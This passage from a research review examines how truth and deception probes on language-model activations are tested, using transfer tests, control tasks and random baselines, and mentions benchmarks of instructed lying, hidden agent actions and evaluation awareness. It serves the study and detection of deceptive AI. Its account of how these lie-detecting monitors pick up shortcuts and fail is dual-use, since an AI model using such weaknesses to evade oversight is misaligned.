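| Instructed lies with a follow-up question | The reason for lying, and then whether training instilled the lie |
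| FIBS | Agents take hidden actions, or the transcript no longer reveals the falsehood |
| Facts plus wrong answers given on instruction | The model plays a character with false beliefs |
| Personas, and answerable and unanswerable questions | The lies are real examples from Liars' Bench |

More complex probes have helped only in some cases. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.47, and a probe that also uses products of activation entries averaged 0.42. On the largest models in the FIBS agent tests, the four probe types scored within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, where the two types that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98 and the linear probes reached 0.89.

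The gains from data are clearer, but they depend on what varies in the extra data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 rows to 153,000. Every smaller set drew equally from all 28 families, so the comparison measures the effect of quantity, not variety. Natarajan and colleagues varied the contents of instruction pairs across 2,000 probes. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The instructions that worked best overall raised the average AUROC by just 0.032. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but that choice used the test labels.

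Making the training data more varied did little when the variety wasn't aimed at a particular shortcut. *Did you lie?* retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Al Zami and colleagues found that adding 30 varied role-play questions worked no better than adding 30 of the original kind.

The stress test gives the clearest example of a gain from data, because its last two probes are both linear. The better one was also trained on one more topic of simple facts, but the main addition was the set of wrong answers given on instruction, which raised the AUROC with the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. The probe trained on 129,776 chat answers scored 0.901. For this shift, a few examples that separate truth from obedience helped more than a much larger dataset without such examples.

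## Whether transfer answers the selectivity critique

Whether a good transfer result makes a control task unnecessary depends on what one doubts about the probe. Critics have raised at least four doubts, and no single test settles them all:

| Doubt | Example | Most direct test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task itself | It memorises that "Paris" goes with "France" | A control task in which items recur, or transfer to new facts | A large probe that learns a general rule, such as addition |
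| The probe reads a shortcut | It detects likely text | Transfer to data in which the shortcut no longer matches truth | A shortcut that holds in both source and target |
| The model doesn't use what the probe reads | The information is a by-product with no effect on the output | An intervention that removes or changes the information | Damage that the intervention does to other information |
| The feature is not the model's belief | It stands for what most people think | Transfer to cases where the two differ, combined with an intervention | Differences that nobody can label |

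The selectivity critique is based on the worry that a complex probe may have "learned the task" itself, which *Pareto Probing* (2020) gives as the usual reason for keeping probes simple. Transfer to new topics is good evidence against the most obvious version of this worry, because memorising which cities go with which countries doesn't help a probe judge statements about animals.

Transfer is weaker evidence if the probe could have learned a general rule itself. Suppose the activations for "37 + 15 = 52" record only the three numbers. A probe that is a large neural network could learn to add from enough labelled examples and then classify new sums correctly, even if the language model had never checked one. A random-label control would also fail to detect this, because random labels contain no rule to learn. A linear probe is safer here, because at best it can compute the difference between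 the stated result and the real sum, and a single threshold cannot separate correct results from both those that are too high and those that are too low. Giving the language model random weights, as Bao and colleagues did, is a more direct check, because a probe that still works must have learned the rule itself.

### High selectivity with poor transfer, and the reverse

A probe that uses only how likely a statement's text is can score very well on selectivity. Under the assumptions used earlier for Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, it would classify about 95% of them correctly. In the control task, each city gets a random label. The probe can't fit random labels for hundreds of cities with only one number per statement, so its control accuracy is close to 50% and its selectivity is about 45 points out of a possible 50. Yet the same probe would do far worse than chance on negated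 statements about cities.

Good transfer can be just as misleading. Suppose one team writes a trivia dataset and a science dataset, and correct answers tend to be longer in both, so length alone predicts the right label for 90% of the answers. A probe for length then has 90% accuracy on each dataset. If a probe trained on the target dataset also reaches 90%, the transferred probe has a recovered accuracy of 100%, even though it contains no information about truth beyond what length supplies.

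The way to catch this probe is to score it only on the 10% of answers where length and truth disagree, all of which it gets wrong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turned this idea into a "spuriousness score":

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that break the correlation, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. The clean classifier is trained on data in which the suspected shortcut never varies, which here would mean answers of similar length. If the clean classifier reaches 90%, the length probe scores 1, and a probe that gets 60% of these examples right scores 0.33. The method only works for shortcuts the researcher has thought of and can label.

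A probe can use a shortcut even when truth alone is enough to fit the training data. Kumar and colleagues proved this for widest-margin classifiers, and so for unpenalised logistic regression. The classifier uses the shortcut whenever the shortcut gives the right label for the examples closest to the boundary. Take two true statements with activations (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two false ones with (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry separates them perfectly, and the second has the same average in both groups. With weights (1, 0), the closest statements are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With weights (1, 1), every statement is at a distance of 1.41, so the widest-margin classifier weights both entries equally. It will misclassify a true statement at (1, −2), which the first entry alone would get right.

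Difference in means gives w = (4, 0) on the same data and avoids the problem. Selectivity cannot distinguish the two probes, because both are linear and neither needs to memorise anything, but transfer can distinguish them only if the target data contains statements like (1, −2).

### Random directions as a baseline

Transfer does not seem to have made the older controls obsolete, because untrained probes can do fairly well on some of the tests that safety researchers use. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) scored CCS probes at their random starting weights, before any training, and counted the better of the two signs, as in the original method. On some easy datasets, these probes had an average accuracy of 75%.

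A short calculation shows what such a result means. Let s be the share of all the variation in the activations that comes from the difference between the average true activation and the average false one. If the two groups are equally large and the remaining variation is normal and spread over many directions, a random direction with the better sign and a threshold halfway between the groups has an average accuracy of

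1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

Under these assumptions, random probes reach 53% when s = 1% and 75% when s = 50%. They therefore reach 75% only if truth, or something that closely matches it in the dataset, accounts for about half of all the variation.

High random scores are therefore a sign that the information is prominent, as one of the CCS paper's authors pointed out in a reply to Roger. The author added that going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes reach 75% on most models and datasets. Still, a reader who compares 95% with 50%, instead of with the 75% random baseline, will overestimate what CCS training added.

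Roger also trained a series of CCS probes, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, and found at least 20 with similar accuracies. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first probe's direction lowered the accuracy of a newly trained probe only from 92% to 91%. But removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The 20 directions can't all be close to the difference in means, because the squares of their cosine similarities with it sum to at most 1, but each can have a small component along it. In-distribution accuracy gives little reason to prefer one of them. Transfer could help choose, because probes that agree on familiar data may disagree on new data.

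Roger also used the test labels to choose each random probe's sign, which gave the probe one bit of information. Mallen and colleagues instead fixed the sign on the source data. They tried ten million random directions on Bob's hard questions and found that directions that separate the answers reasonably well are fairly common. Some of these track the truth and others track Bob's answers. A single probe that transfers well is therefore weaker evidence than its AUROC suggests, unless it also beats most random directions tested under the same conditions.

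### A control that reproduces most of a transfer score

The best evidence that transfer scores need controls comes from a recent study of a different concept, evaluation awareness. Evaluation-awareness probes try to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then check whether the resulting direction separates the two kinds of prompts in another dataset, which makes this a transfer test.

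Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed a published set of such directions. Each was the average of 204 differences between paired prompts, a − b. To remove the direction's content but keep everything else, Noël multiplied each difference by a randomly chosen sign before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

The score in this field is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a direction can score well even if it has the wrong sign or works at only one layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free control scored 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

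The makeup of the target dataset helps explain this. One class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier given only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. When two groups differ this much in form, many directions will separate them to some extent, and picking the best layer and sign raises the score further. The target dataset therefore can't be used to distinguish a probe for evaluation awareness from a probe for question format. The comparison doesn't show that counting words beats probing, because the word-count classifier was trained on labels from this dataset and the probes were not.

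Noël then held the task text fixed and varied the sentences around it, using six wordings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use. Two directions built with the same sentences but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different sentences had an average similarity of 0.37. The correlation between a model's score and its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher could have reported that scores rise with size or that they fall. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that, for deception probes, the choice of instructions mattered far more than the choice of facts.

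Noël's conclusions are about the method, not about whether models represent being tested. Researchers build many truth directions the same way, but the problem is probably smaller where true and false statements share a template. On Mishra and colleagues' medical questions, for example, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed close to chance even at the best layer. How much of a transfer score a content-free direction can reproduce depends on the target dataset, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

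The original control tasks can also still prevent mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to find the answers to simple tasks in a model's activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes' ten best guesses included the right answer more than 82% of the time, but Nadaf rejected all six results of this kind because of the control task. A probe can do well by listing common colours, since the same few colours are right for many objects.

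### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Neither selectivity nor transfer can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made this point with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, but probes still read the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on sentences of every tense. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors. In a similar comparison, replacing these with random vectors lowered probe accuracy for one model from 82% to 61%.

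To test use directly, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed its direction from BERT's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT could still identify the word at each position, which it had done 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results in percent:

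| Property removed | Accuracy of the original probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing the information about where phrases start did not hurt BERT's predictions, although the probe had found it with 85% accuracy. Across all six properties tested, a probe's accuracy barely predicted how much BERT needed the property. The last row shows why the random control matters. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing almost any 738 directions ruins its predictions, and only about five points of the drop in accuracy are specific to grammatical relations. This row is therefore weak evidence for Elazar and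 colleagues' claim that grammatical relations matter to BERT.

The results for phrases also depend on the setting. When BERT predicted a hidden word, as it does in training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. So a model may use information in only some settings.

Kumar and colleagues found a deeper problem with this method. If the probe's direction mixes the property with something correlated, removing the direction damages both. In the earlier four-statement example, the widest-margin probe for truth had w = (1, 1). Suppose the model's output depends only on the second entry. Removing the probe's direction changes that entry, so the output changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had used truth. Kumar and colleagues saw this happen with classifiers they had trained not to use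 a property. On a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, repeatedly removing information about words like "not" reduced such a classifier to guessing whenever the presence of those words was correlated with the task's labels. The accuracy of an intervention therefore depends on whether the probe has avoided shortcuts, which a transfer test examines.

Successfully steering a model by adding a direction doesn't prove that a probe reads what the model normally uses. Nadaf tested "function vectors", directions that make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though applying the unsteered model's own output step to its activations didn't reveal the answer at any layer. Nadaf could read the answer with neural-network probes in five of those ten cases, but not with any method in the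 other five. A direction can evidently change what a model does without being a good place to read the answer.

Use and transfer may still be connected. Mallen and colleagues found that difference-in-means directions affected their quirky models' outputs far more than logistic regression directions did, and they cite earlier arguments that features that cause an outcome remain more predictive of it when the data change. Their transfer results offer little support for this, since the two methods did about equally well on Bob's hard questions. A probe that stays accurate while a model gives Bob's wrong answers has found information that didn't determine the answer, at least directly. A lie detector should do this, but it means that good transfer to an untruthful persona isn't evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

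### Generalization tests in older probing work

It would be wrong to say that researchers who probed for grammar had no standard of this kind. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, asked whether a model trained on 104 languages represents grammar in the same way across languages. Their probe reconstructs a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its words' activations, after a linear transformation. They trained it on ten languages, tested it on an eleventh, and repeated this for each language in turn. The score is the share of grammatical links it places correctly:

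| Probe's training data | Average score (%) | Gain over the best baseline | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target language | 76.8 | 22.0 | 100% |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 | 70.5% |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 | 88% |

The last column is calculated in the same way as the performance gap recovered, with a baseline as the floor and training on the target as the ceiling. The average covers a wide range, from 32% for Chinese to 86% for Latvian. One of Chi and colleagues' two baselines was an older control, the same model with random weights in every layer above the word vectors. They also tested whether the probes relied on word order, and found that probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before nouns did no worse on French adjectives that follow the noun.

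Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes for grammar use word meaning as a shortcut. For example, someone who knows that dogs chase cats can guess how the words in "the dog chased the cat" relate. They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences with many words replaced by invented ones of the same grammatical type, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The grammar stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well.

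On sentences with invented words, one probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 points across three language models, although BERT still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. For a second probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, while GPT-2 scored below the rule of linking each word to the next one. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack grammar, since the probes could have caused the drop. Checking this would have required training probes on invented words too, and they didn't have enough of them. Some transfer failures of truth probes are similarly hard to interpret because no probe was trained on the new kind of data to show what score was achievable.

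Other studies held out less. Ravichander and colleagues used different words to carry the probed property in training and testing, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Kumar and colleagues scored classifiers on the groups where a correlation doesn't hold, which amounts to a transfer test within one dataset.

These tests did not become a general requirement. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method and its problems, recommends upper and lower bounds, controls, measures of a probe's complexity, and interventions, but its closing recommendations don't include testing on a different distribution. It says that researchers had not thoroughly studied the effect of a probe's dataset. It also says that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Truth is a property of whole sentences, so the control that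 safety researchers inherited didn't fit their problem well.

Safety researchers added two requirements to the older transfer tests. First, the target must include cases where the model's own output is wrong because of training, an instruction or a role. BERT had not been trained or instructed to misreport Latvian grammar, so Chi and colleagues didn't need to ask whether their probe followed the model's knowledge or its answers. Second, the probe must work where nobody has labels. Chi and colleagues had correct trees for every language, and for one comparison they chose the best source language after seeing the target scores. Mallen and colleagues' easy-to-hard tests treat the target labels as unavailable until the final scoring, so researchers can't use them to choose the sign, layer or threshold.

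### Four standards for a belief

A probe may read a feature the model uses without reading a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein address this doubt with four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

They want accuracy only on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it too. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. But accuracy on such questions can't distinguish truth from common belief.

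Coherence covers transfer to new sentence forms. If a method can read the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also work when the two are joined by "and", and it should give the opposite result when either is negated. A coherence test doesn't need labels, so researchers could run it on questions whose answers they can't check. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe that gives high scores to both "even" and "odd" is not reading a coherent belief. The test is weak, however, because CCS satisfies a version of it and can still find a character's opinion.

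Uniformity is the standard closest to transfer across topics. If the direction of truth reverses from one subject to another, the representation is not uniform for a fixed probe, even if a second probe could read the second subject well. But Herrmann and Levinstein make the standard relative to the methods available. If researchers could use a theory to predict which layer to read for each kind of statement, beliefs stored at different layers could still be uniform. On this view, the failure of one linear probe at one layer is evidence against a simple representation, not against belief in general. Herrmann and Levinstein call the standard pragmatic because a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that doesn't help anyone trying to read it.

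Use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take for a walk in the rain while pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that representation. This test is more demanding than changing a model's answer from "true" to "false", because the belief has to affect a decision about something else. Accurate beliefs help a deceptive model as well as an honest one, so predicting how the output should change requires knowing what the model is trying to do.

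Selectivity is not one of the four standards, but a probe that has learned the task itself is unlikely to meet all four. It could be accurate, and also coherent and uniform if its rule were general enough, but the model's decisions would not depend on what the probe computes. Herrmann and Levinstein also don't say how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation, so their standards don't settle whether the probe failed or the model's beliefs changed when Lampinen and colleagues later found that scores reversed during role-play.

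### Answer, replacement or complement

The argument that transfer answers the selectivity critique is strongest for a linear probe that works on topics and facts absent from its training data. Memorised labels can't help it there, and a linear probe can do little computation of its own. If the probe also falls to chance when the model has random weights, it is unlikely to have learned the task by itself. This is a convincing reply to the critique that Hewitt and Liang actually made.

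Some would go further and drop selectivity altogether, since it adds nothing to accuracy when each statement gets its own random label. One can also argue that the division of labour between probe and model is irrelevant to safety. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people or the model it supplements, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a person and a probe are each right 80% of the time about yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, an answer on which they agree is right with a probability of

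0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

But this argument also shows that a transfer score doesn't measure whether a probe adds anything to human judgement. A probe that copies human judgement also has an accuracy of 80%, but its agreement with the person adds no information, so the probability stays at 0.80. The two probes get the same transfer score, though only the other one is worth having. Telling them apart requires knowing what each probe reads or testing them on questions where people are usually wrong. Users of a lie detector also can't measure its accuracy on the statements that matter most to them, so they need a reason to expect that it will keep working on those statements. A good score on other data is only part of that reason.

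The evidence therefore favours combining transfer with controls, but the controls should apply to the transferred score. The simplest control is to shuffle the source labels, retrain the probe, repeat every choice of layer and sign, and score the result on the target. If nothing leaks from the target labels, the average AUROC should be 0.5, but a single shuffled probe could score far from that by chance. Under the assumptions used earlier for random probes, when truth accounts for half of the variation in the target, half of all random directions have an AUROC above 0.83 or below 0.17. Researchers therefore need hundreds of shuffled probes and should check where the real probe falls among them. A second control is a classifier trained on the source's text alone and tested on the same target. If it does as well as the probe, the two datasets share a shortcut in their wording, and the transfer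 test can't show that the probe found anything else.
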